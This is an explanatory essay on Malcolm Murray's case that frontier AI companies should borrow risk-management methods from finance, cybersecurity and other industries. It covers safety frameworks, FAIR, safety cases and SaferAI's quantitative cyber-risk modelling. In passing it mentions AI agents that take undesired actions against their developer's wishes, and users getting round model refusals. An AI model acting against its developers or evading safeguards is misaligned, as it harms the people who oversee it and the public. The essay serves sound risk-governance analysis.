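# Malcolm Murray's Case for Established Risk Management at AI Companies

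## What Murray argues and which company policies he criticises

Risk management means working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and deciding what to do about it. Banks, insurers and factories have done this for decades. The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, only began to publish their methods in 2023. In April 2025, the risk-management specialist Malcolm Murray complained in an essay on the commentary site AI Frontiers, *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries*, that these companies were reinventing tools that other industries already had. The essay is part of a wider body of work, much of it by Murray and his colleagues, on how AI companies should measure risk, limit it and answer for it.

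Murray came to AI from corporate risk work. According to The Org's career profile *Malcolm Murray*, he worked from 2015 to 2023 at the advisory firm Gartner, where he oversaw research on risk and audit. In September 2024 he became head of research at SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. In Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, he recalls earning the title "superforecaster" by scoring in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) still listed him under SaferAI in July 2026.

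### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Murray criticises safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their frontier AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

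A few companies already published such frameworks when the UK and South Korea announced, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, that sixteen companies had agreed to do so before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Under the agreement, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and to say how it would keep its models below them. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model at all. The promise was voluntary, and not every company kept it. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier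 Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' policies. IBM and Samsung Electronics, which also signed in Seoul, appear on neither list.

Under most frameworks, a company picks a danger, for example that its model might help someone make a biological weapon, and describes in advance a level of ability, called a capability threshold, at which that danger would become severe. The company then tests its models against the threshold, typically before release and sometimes during training. Once a model reaches it, the company must have stronger safeguards in place, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and measures to stop users from misusing it. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies.

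The thresholds are mostly descriptions in words. In the version METR compared, Anthropic set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". It will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk, and it requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches "Critical".

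The Seoul text did not require companies to build their frameworks around model ability. According to AGORA's copy, signatories could also define thresholds by estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. They agreed that their risk assessments should consider that setting, and to take international standards into account. The companies had already promised, in outline, much of what Murray went on to ask for.

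### The standard steps, and why capability is not risk

Established risk management follows a fairly settled sequence, although the names of the steps vary between standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the sequence based on ISO 31000, the general international standard. An organisation first decides what to examine and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies risks, assesses them, evaluates them against that limit, and treats the ones that are too high. Governance, meaning oversight, records and clear responsibility, continues throughout.

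Take a café owner whose kitchen uses peanuts.

- **Identification:** she notices that a customer with an allergy could eat a cake with traces of nuts in it.
- **Assessment:** she asks how often that might happen and how ill the customer would be. Perhaps a few allergic people come in each week, and a bad reaction can kill.
- **Evaluation:** she compares this with what she is prepared to accept, and decides that the chance of a death is too high.
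- **Treatment:** she labels the cakes and keeps a separate set of knives, or she gives up peanuts.
- **Governance:** one employee answers for the labels, somebody else checks the kitchen now and then, and the owner hears about near misses.

A model's capability is what it can do, whether or not anyone is ever harmed, and a company can measure it by setting the model tasks. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. To work out the risk from a capability, someone has to ask who would use it, what they would want, what would stand in their way and how much damage would follow.

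Some invented figures illustrate the difference between capability and risk. Suppose ten groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, which averages one success every ten years. A new model then raises the success rate to five in a hundred, or one success every two years on average. Testing the model might, at best, reveal the change in the success rate, but not how many groups will try. If the prospect of AI help tempts forty groups instead of ten, the average rises to two successes a year. If better policing leaves only two groups, it falls to one every ten years, the same as before the model existed. The risk differs by a factor of twenty between these last two cases, although the model's capability is the same.

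Real frameworks blur this distinction somewhat. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then asking which abilities a model would need. Meta looks at whether a model would uniquely enable particular threat scenarios. Both companies therefore consider routes to harm when they set thresholds. But they usually decide that a model has reached a threshold based on its abilities, which they can assess without estimating how likely the harm is.

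### The argument of the essay

Murray's case comes down to four premises and a recommendation:

1. Regulation lags behind AI, so companies have to manage the risk themselves.
2. Their methods have grown up apart from older risk disciplines.
3. AI risk has four traits that no other single field combines: it changes fast, it has adversaries, it is broad, and it falls on society.
4. Each of these traits has a counterpart in a discipline that already deals with it.
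5. Companies should therefore borrow from those disciplines.

Murray's premise about regulation is now the most out of date. In April 2025 he expected legal battles to delay full implementation of the EU's AI Act and the United States to end up with a patchwork of state laws. Since then California has passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the EU has issued a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Lawmakers have partly caught up, but both sets of rules, as METR quotes them, keep the companies' existing approach of setting thresholds by capability. Companies that sign the EU code must define their risk tiers by model capabilities and may add estimates of risk. California's law likewise requires developers to describe how they judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The new rules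 do little to weaken Murray's conclusion, because he wanted company risk management to be a lasting complement to regulation as well as a stopgap.

Murray's more important claim is that company methods have evolved "in a vacuum", but the essay offers little evidence for it. He names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI but quotes none of their policies. He finds it confusing but harmless that companies say "red-teaming" and "evaluations" where other industries would say "risk assessment". The serious fault, in his view, is that a company's precautions may bear no relation to the level of risk its systems pose. A framework of capability thresholds can have this fault, because the company ties its safeguards to what a system can do and may never work out how much risk it poses.

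Ziosi and colleagues give the claim firmer support. They reviewed the literature stage by stage and concluded that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it. Murray is one of the paper's 29 authors, so the conclusion is not independent of him, but the group is much broader than SaferAI.

Murray suggests two reasons why capable AI companies ignore the mature profession of risk management. First, he thinks AI engineers lean towards "technology-first" thinking, which starts from what the system can do, whereas a risk manager would start from the harm and work back. Second, AI has a reputation for complexity. People call AI models black boxes, so they may assume that managing the risk must be equally complex and technical. Murray replies that a company can manage the risk of an opaque system with transparent methods. He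 hedges both explanations and offers no interviews or company documents to support them. Ziosi and colleagues point to a plainer cause that he leaves out. The existing international standards for AI risk mostly address narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and largely predate general-purpose models. A company looking for a ready-made standard in 2023 would not have found one that fitted.

Murray argues that the technology-first habit can make risk estimates too low or too high. A developer who builds no full scenario of how harm would happen may forget that some people have strong reasons to cause it, and so underestimate its likelihood. The same developer may overlook what Murray calls societal friction, the obstacles that institutions and habits pose to any new technology, and so overestimate how much harm will come and how soon. This point is fair, and unusual in a debate where critics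 mostly accuse companies of understating danger. Murray could add that ignoring motives can also lead to overestimates, because a developer who assumes that everyone able to mount an attack would want to will put the risk too high.

The heart of the essay is the matching of traits to disciplines. For each trait Murray sets aside some fields as a poor guide and turns to another:

| Trait of AI risk | Poor guide, in Murray's view | Discipline to borrow from |
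|---|---|---|
| Changes fast | Nuclear power, whose technology changes slowly | Finance |
| Has adversaries | Fields that deal with accidents or the weather | Cybersecurity |
| Is broad | Mining, where the typical scenario is an injury from a faulty machine | Enterprise risk management |
| Falls on society | Methods that protect one person or company | Environmental risk assessment |

Murray illustrates the speed of change with the end of 2024, when observers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were saying that AI progress had hit a wall, and OpenAI's o3 model then broke records in mathematics, coding and reasoning. He counts AI agents that take undesired actions as adversaries, along with malicious people. The risks range from harmful images to biological weapons, and his answer to this breadth is enterprise risk management, the practice of handling all of a company's risks together,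 from lawsuits to broken supply chains. He describes harm to society as what economists call an externality. If a terrorist uses an AI system to make a weapon, the public suffers and the developer may not. He then takes one technique from each discipline, such as having a named manager for every type of risk, as banks do.

The argument depends heavily on the step from the fourth premise to the recommendation. Murray matches the traits one at a time, but AI has all of them at once. A bank's risk committee acts quickly partly because the bank itself stands to lose the money. The essay does not address whether the same committee would act quickly inside an AI company, when strangers would bear most of the loss. Murray also calls the borrowing from finance "straightforward", a claim that is easier to make about a technique described in a paragraph than about one in use. Two months earlier, *A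 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which Murray co-wrote, had proposed a full and more detailed scheme. No direct published reply to the essay has come to light, and its newsletter edition shows no reader comments.

### The 2026 restatement

Murray returned to the subject in 2026 with *The Map and the Territory in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published shortly after Ziosi and colleagues' paper of 24 February. In it, he criticises companies for searching too little for unknown risks, using capability tests in place of risk assessment, and having weak governance.

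The 2025 essay says little about the gap in the search for unknown risks. Most frameworks begin from a short list of dangers, usually biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A company that tests only for the dangers on its list is unlikely to find others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, makes a related but much stronger argument. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that even if the smartest people listed every plausible danger and its warning signs, the list would be incomplete "in potentially fatal ways", because frontier AI may do things nobody could have expected. If that is right, a wider search is still worthwhile, but no company could treat it as finished.

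Murray's complaint about capability tests is a more specific version of his earlier criticism of what he called technology-first thinking. Ziosi and colleagues offer some support for it, reporting that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Without such a list, a company has little to connect its test scores to harm.

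METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve policies, so the fault in governance must lie in how binding those provisions are. At least one company has changed its provisions since the essay. In February 2026 Anthropic reorganised its policy around a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic says that in April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of those reports and to approve the reviewers. The Trust is a body outside the company's management that helps to choose its board. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group where Murray has been an affiliate, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency. But its researchers also observed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company still largely reports on itself, and they worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

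## Do methods from other industries fit AI?

Murray matches each of four traits of AI risk with a technique from an older field. Some of these techniques need little more than the right people and the authority to act. Others depend on records, laws or stable technology that AI companies do not have.

### Speed: risk owners who meet as a committee

Murray worries that each new model can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the pace of progress for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They used models' "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's mostly software tasks, it was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows roughly tenfold a year, so by the time of an annual review,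 the previous one would describe far weaker models. Test results therefore become outdated quickly, although a longer time horizon does not mean proportionately more risk.

Murray says banks make one person responsible for each type of risk, such as investment losses or a shortage of cash, and for watching for new threats. These risk owners meet regularly as a committee. The committee deals only with risk, so it can act fast, and its members can see where two types of risk overlap. Murray proposes that AI companies appoint owners for risks such as national security, discrimination, malware and unemployment. If the malware owner learned that a new model was much better at finding flaws in software, the national security owner would need to know that week, but without a committee might not hear until the next formal review.

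Murray's example of speed in finance is a trading floor that can lose millions in seconds, too fast for a committee to respond. Banks control such losses by setting limits in advance on what a trader may hold. AI companies' capability thresholds are more like those limits than like a committee, so in this respect the companies had already borrowed from finance, perhaps unknowingly.

The 2008 financial crisis is a harder test. Large banks already had risk officers and risk committees, yet the majority report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, published in January 2011, named "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" as a key cause of the crisis. Senior managers at the insurer AIG did not understand the terms and risks of its $79 billion exposure to mortgage-related securities. Merrill Lynch's top managers discovered late that the bank held $55 billion of supposedly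 super-safe mortgage securities, which later lost billions.

Committees may still be useful. An international group of financial supervisors reported in March 2008 that the firms which had coped better tended to share information about risk across the organisation, which is what Murray wants the committee for. But the failures suggest that naming risk owners achieves little if bad news does not reach senior managers, or if none of them will give up profit because of it. An AI company could easily copy the meetings, but it would also need to let its risk owners delay a release, which is harder.

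### Adversaries: the FAIR model

A storm does not look for the weakest window, but a burglar does. Cybersecurity specialists therefore have to estimate what attackers want and can do, as well as how strong the defences are. Murray recommends FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which splits a risk into parts that an analyst can estimate one at a time. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, the published standard for FAIR, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. It sets out the relations between the parts in words, which amount to three multiplications:

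- Threat event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action
- Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability
- Expected yearly loss = loss event frequency × average loss magnitude

A contact is any connection between an attacker and a target, such as a scan of a hospital's network. A threat event is an actual attack, and a loss event is an attack that succeeds. The probability of action depends on what the attacker hopes to gain, the effort required and the chance of getting caught. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds. An analyst can take it from past records or estimate it by comparing the attackers' skill and resources with the strength of the defences.

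The invented figures below follow one hospital as an AI model first helps its attackers and the hospital then improves its defences.

| | Before AI help | With AI help | With better defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probability of action | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Attacks per year | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Vulnerability | 5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 1 | 4 | 1 |
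| Average loss | £500,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | £500,000 | £2 million | £500,000 |

AI help doubles the number of attacks by reducing the effort they take, and doubles the share that succeed. A real analysis would use ranges instead of single figures, since most losses are small and a few are enormous.

Murray would extend this kind of analysis to everything around an AI model: its tools, its intended and unintended users, its safeguards and the paths to harm. That would correct a fault in safety frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues say that capability thresholds mostly indicate whether a harm is possible, but The Open Group warns that executives cannot set priorities from possibilities alone.

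FAIR's point of view fits AI less well. The analyst counts losses to the "primary stakeholder", the party that owns or answers for the asset under attack. Harm to anyone else counts only if they react, for example by suing. In the hospital example, an AI company that ran FAIR on its own losses would record none of the extra £1.5 million a year unless somebody held it responsible. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar confusion over the term "threat modelling", which in cybersecurity means finding threats to a system, while AI companies often use it for threats that the system poses to everyone else. An AI developer can keep FAIR's arithmetic, but it has to count the losses to society as a whole.

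The standard also assumes that the factors are independent of one another. A widely used AI model can make attacks cheaper and attackers more skilled at the same time, and it can do so for attacks on thousands of hospitals, so heavy losses at one hospital are likely to coincide with heavy losses at many others. FAIR also has no obvious place for the AI agents that Murray counts among the adversaries. The Open Group treats malicious programs as extensions of the people who made them, which does not fit an agent that acts against its developer's wishes. Nobody has a record of such agents' motives from which to estimate a probability of action.

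### Breadth: two independent checks

No single team is likely to understand every kind of danger an AI company faces. Murray borrows a practice from enterprise risk management, which is to have two sets of auditors, one inside the company but independent of the people it checks, and one from a separate organisation. The internal auditors know the systems and the external auditors bring other skills, so one group may catch what the other misses. If each group overlooked one flaw in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would overlook one flaw in twenty-five.

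The benefit shrinks if the two groups share blind spots. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the outside assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. They compare this with well-documented conflicts of interest in financial auditing. AI companies could therefore adopt the weakness along with the practice.

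### Harm to society: environmental assessment and the problem of incentives

According to Murray, environmental risk assessors consider health, ecological, economic and aesthetic harm together, and weigh different kinds of evidence differently. For a proposed quarry, they might consider both dust measurements and residents' testimony, and count asthma, lost wildlife and a spoiled view as harms. Murray wants AI assessments to be equally broad, covering people, property and the economy as a whole.

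Different kinds of harm are hard to weigh against each other. Ziosi and colleagues find little research on whether existing ways of adding up risks work for frontier AI, where the harms range from financial loss to discrimination and mass death. Some industries accept a new risk if they achieve an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Under that rule, an AI company might accept giving makers of biological weapons slightly more help because it had greatly reduced online fraud. Whether it should be able to make that trade depends on values as much as on evidence, and the company would be deciding for people outside it.

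A more basic objection is that Murray describes a problem of incentives but recommends a method of assessment. A company can learn exactly how much harm it may do to others and still have no financial reason to prevent it. The US National Environmental Policy Act, for example, requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects, but it does not require them to choose the least harmful option.

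Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, suggest that courts could supply the missing incentive. They cite a 1932 case in which a US court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a court could take the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework as evidence of reasonable care, even if most developers ignored it. The framework's official companion guidance suggests having a plan to halt any system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that companies without such a plan may already be negligent, though they cite no ruling that applies the argument to an AI developer.

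Kierans and colleagues base their case for disclosure partly on medicine. When a patient is harmed after a doctor follows an AI system's advice, a court may be unable to tell whether the doctor or the system was at fault. They therefore want developers to document their tests, safety decisions and unexpected discoveries throughout development. A broad assessment of the kind Murray recommends would help here by showing what the company knew and when.

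Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that liability applies only after the event and cannot prevent every harm. It is also weakest for the most severe harms, such as an engineered pandemic, because the damage could far exceed everything an AI company owns and the threat of a lawsuit would then deter the company too little. But unlike Murray's fourth pairing, liability gives a company a reason to act on its assessment.

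### Whether methods can travel from slow industries to a fast one

Murray sets nuclear power aside because its technology changes slowly. But the SaferAI framework he co-wrote adapts practices from nuclear power and aviation. Papadatos, one of his co-authors, likens current AI risk management to nuclear safety before 1975, when the industry still relied on qualitative methods.

The two positions are compatible only if the pace of change affects some parts of a method more than others. Nuclear engineers work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and forwards from a fault to its possible results. An AI company can reason the same way however fast its models change. But the failure rates engineers use in this analysis come from years of experience with similar equipment. An AI company would have to estimate those rates with far less evidence and revise them with each important model.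 The pace of change is therefore a poor reason to reject a whole industry's methods, as the essay does, though it raises the questions of how long a result will last and whether the company can repeat the work in time.

In the essay, Murray also calls "evaluations" a harmless new label for risk assessment, but in his 2026 restatement he criticises companies for treating capability tests as risk assessments. The later view is right. Ziosi and colleagues say that companies have little guidance on how to feed test results into a wider estimate of risk. The results are also unreliable, since small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter them, and a test may give the model fewer attempts or poorer tools than its users will have. The label is therefore harmful, because it hides the missing step between test results and an estimate of risk. This correction helps Murray's general case, since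 companies would have much less to learn from other industries if their evaluations were already risk assessments.

### Learning from accidents, or before them

Older industries learned much of what they know from failures. Kierans and colleagues note that past failures shaped aviation's safety standards, which now require developers to document aircraft software throughout its life. Ziosi and colleagues similarly point out that practitioners in established fields know the limits of their safeguards from long use. Many AI safeguards are recent, and some have no sustained record in the real world.

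If AI companies wait for a comparable record, the accidents that teach them most may do more harm than society can bear. Smaller incidents, which public databases collect, are a partial substitute. However, Ziosi and colleagues warn that most reporting is voluntary and favours cases that attract attention over the most likely or most severe ones. They add that few reported incidents lead to any visible response.

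Experience does not guarantee that an industry will learn, and a careless organisation can use a mature method to appear careful. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that nuclear governance in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, draws a different lesson from the lack of experience. Nuclear risk assessors concentrate on a limited set of events that could damage a reactor's core. The possible harms from AI are broader and vaguer, and the most worrying ones involve future systems that nobody can yet study, so there are no case studies or statistics. Mature risk management could take decades, so Karnofsky suggests that companies publish rough commitments early, then test and improve them as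 they do their products. He defends safety frameworks on these grounds, and thinks critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open than to complain about a lack of rigour. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Murray does not answer this argument in his essay, but his side has good replies. An early version need not start from scratch, and a company can appoint a risk owner or hire an auditor without waiting for the science to mature. The comparison with products is also flawed, because customers soon complain about a bad product, whereas a bad safety policy may look fine until it fails. If a company writes down a full path to harm, with an estimate for each step, new evidence can show which step was wrong.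 A loosely worded commitment is much harder to correct. Revisions can also weaken a policy, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of progress.

Karnofsky is still right that early practice will be imperfect, and figures based on guesses can create false confidence. But the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Murray wants companies to adopt better methods from the start, and Karnofsky's argument is consistent with improving those methods over time.

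### What does not carry over

Ziosi and colleagues, Murray among them, list 39 open problems in frontier AI risk management. They describe at least 18 as a mismatch with established risk management or a challenge to it. Twelve of the 39 are failures to apply methods on which experts broadly agree, and most of the remaining problems reflect a lack of scientific consensus. Murray's advice to borrow from other industries works best for those twelve. Where a problem is labeled a mismatch or challenge, either AI companies have departed from sound practice or the older methods need changing, and the label doesn't show which.

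Some older methods do need changing. In HAZOP, for example, engineers apply guidewords such as "more" or "less" to each part of a process. In a chemical plant, they might ask what happens if a pipe is under more pressure than it was designed for. The exercise assumes a system with clear boundaries and an intended way of working, but a general-purpose model has a wide range of uses, many of which its developer never planned.

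Safety engineers also prefer to remove a hazard from the design before relying on guards or warnings. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that filtering can prevent a model from learning complex subjects in science and engineering, but that it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" a harmful ability, but determined users can often restore it. So an AI developer cannot assume, as an engineer might, that a safeguard built into the design will last.

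Established industries also judge a product against a fairly stable standard. AI companies increasingly ask how much risk a model adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. If every company adds a little risk to a baseline that keeps rising, the total risk can grow a great deal without any single release looking dangerous.

The sharpest disagreement is over the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and some AI companies now use a version of them. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. They say safety cases were designed for mature systems and are less useful when the risks are numerous or hard to define. A safety case may also create a false sense of safety, because it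 cannot rule out unknown risks.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think the problem lies in how AI researchers have adapted the safety case. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI versions mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release, and rely on the fact that tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not merely because test flights did not end in a crash. They want developers to look for hazards before training, change the data or training methods in response, and keep checking after release. Otherwise, they argue, developers cannot cite the record of nuclear power or aviation in support of an AI safety case, because the case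 leaves out most of what those industries did.

Their criticism is close to Murray's complaint about relabelling, except that AI researchers have kept the old name and dropped much of the method. It does not fully answer Ziosi and colleagues. AI developers often cannot say how a change in training data will affect what a model can do, whereas an aircraft engineer can usually explain why a design change makes an engine safer. A safety case that begins earlier would therefore still contain gaps where an engineer would have an explanation. But the developer would have to write those gaps down, and would find them while there was still time to change the model.

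## Setting an acceptable level of risk and estimating it

Murray wants companies to match their precautions to the risk. To do this, a company has to decide how much risk it will accept, then estimate how much risk its model creates and how much its safeguards remove. Murray's essay only sketches how to do this, but the SaferAI framework by Campos and colleagues sets out a procedure.

### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

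A company using the framework first looks for risks. It takes known risks from published research and leaves one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. To find unknown risks, it uses open-ended red teaming, which means probing a model for dangers without limiting the search to those already listed. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long documents. An assessor who considered only what such a model had learned about biology in training would miss what it could do with material a user supplied later. Campos and colleagues want both staff and outsiders to do the probing, and they want the company to promise not to suppress the outsiders' findings.

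The company then sets a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it will accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. Campos and colleagues point to aviation, where a regulator sets the limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures, those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flight by one aircraft.

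Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process. Until regulators do, a company should consult the public and state its own tolerance, because it already accepts some risk when it decides its safeguards are good enough. If the severity of a harm is hard to express in money or lives, the company can describe an event and set a maximum probability for it, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

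A risk tolerance for AI also has to cover the whole industry. If ten companies each ran an independent 1% annual risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10% a year. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI, so somebody would have to divide that total among the companies.

The company then does risk modelling, tracing the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to real harm so that it can estimate each one. The nuclear and aviation industries call their version probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers use a fault tree to reason backward from a failure to its causes and an event tree to reason forward from an initial event to its outcomes, and they put a probability on each branch.

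The company cannot observe risk directly, so it relies on two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how high a risk is, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as how often users get round a model's refusals. The company sets thresholds in pairs, so that if a model reaches a KRI threshold, its safeguards must meet the matching KCI threshold. If the safeguards fall short, development stops until they meet it. Existing safety frameworks have this "if-then" form. The SaferAI framework adds a risk tolerance, which the company can use to work out how good the safeguards need to be.

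Campos and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional rule about Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. If a model scores 60%, the company must protect it against theft at "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of causing more than $500 million in damage below 1%. (The paper prints "below $500M", evidently by mistake.) This rule would not be enough for a model on public sale, because protection against theft doesn't stop customers from misusing it. The framework therefore also calls for KCIs on misuse and, for very capable models, on positive evidence that the model will not cause harm. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that in early 2025 no method could supply such evidence with high confidence.

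Most of this work can come before the final training run, the long computation that produces the model. A company can study known risks, work out how they could lead to harm, and set its tolerance and thresholds before the model exists. It can also use scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more computing power and data, to forecast which KRI thresholds the model will cross, so that it has time to prepare the safeguards. Campos and colleagues want an early start because strong security takes a long time to build, and because a company close to a release date is under commercial pressure to compromise on safety. Open-ended red teaming is an exception because it can find surprises only in a model that exists, so the least expected dangers tend to be found when this pressure is greatest.

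### A worked example

Some invented figures show how the parts fit together. Suppose that a company models one type of cyberattack with a formula much like FAIR's:

Yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
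| Yearly harm | $10 million | $21.6 million |

Each change looks modest, but together they more than double the harm, from $10 million to $21.6 million. If the tolerance is $15 million, safeguards must remove $6.6 million, or about 31% of the total. But an AI company's safeguards cannot affect the $10 million of harm that would happen without AI, so they have to block about 57% of the $11.6 million that AI adds.

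Here the KRI threshold is the test score at which the company expects harm of $21.6 million, and the KCI threshold is the 57%. Once the company has fixed any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold, the risk model determines the third:

| What the company fixes | What follows |
|---|---|
| A tolerance of $15 million, and a model that would raise harm to $21.6 million | Safeguards must block at least 57% of the added harm |
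| A tolerance of $15 million, and safeguards that block 40% | The model may raise harm to $18.3 million at most, before safeguards |
| A model that would raise harm to $21.6 million, and safeguards that block 40% | The company is accepting harm of about $17 million, whatever tolerance it has announced |

Campos and colleagues say that few safeguards are available against the most serious AI risks. A company will therefore often be in the middle row, where it can adjust only how capable a model it builds.

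A company that worries about catastrophes needs a limit on their probability as well as on average harm, because an average can hide a small chance of a very large loss. A 2% chance each year of losing $500 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10 million every year, but only the first exceeds a limit of a 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million.

### The December 2025 cyber study

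In December 2025, SaferAI researchers published three papers on how to replace invented figures like these with real estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) makes the general case. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states.

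The method uses the same four factors as the worked example, but breaks the chance of success into the steps an attacker has to complete. The researchers first use crime statistics and past cases to estimate a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. An expert then reviews it. To test this kind of review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

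One scenario concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The baseline has ten criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to roughly $102 million in damage a year. As a rough check, the researchers scaled up the groups' implied ransom income to cover all ransomware groups and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024.

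The researchers then estimate uplift, the increase in risk when attackers use AI. For KRIs they chose Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which is a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI model that could reliably solve a given task but nothing harder. The experts estimated how many groups would attack with the model's help and how often they would succeed, which lets the researchers convert a test score into an estimate of risk. Murray and four co-authors had tried the same approach on a smaller scale in March 2025, linking Cybench scores to a single risk factor.

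This takes a lot of expert time. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. The researchers ran the exercise as a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

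For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five simulated experts with different professional backgrounds, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values. They combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times with different picks and experts. The result is a range of possible yearly losses and how likely each is.

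Seven of the nine scenarios showed uplift with the AI available in October 2025, and amateur email fraud showed the most. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios.

Estimated risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would hinder such attackers more than help them. Murray and colleagues also attribute the falls to a statistical effect, since the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average if the baseline range is lopsided. The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

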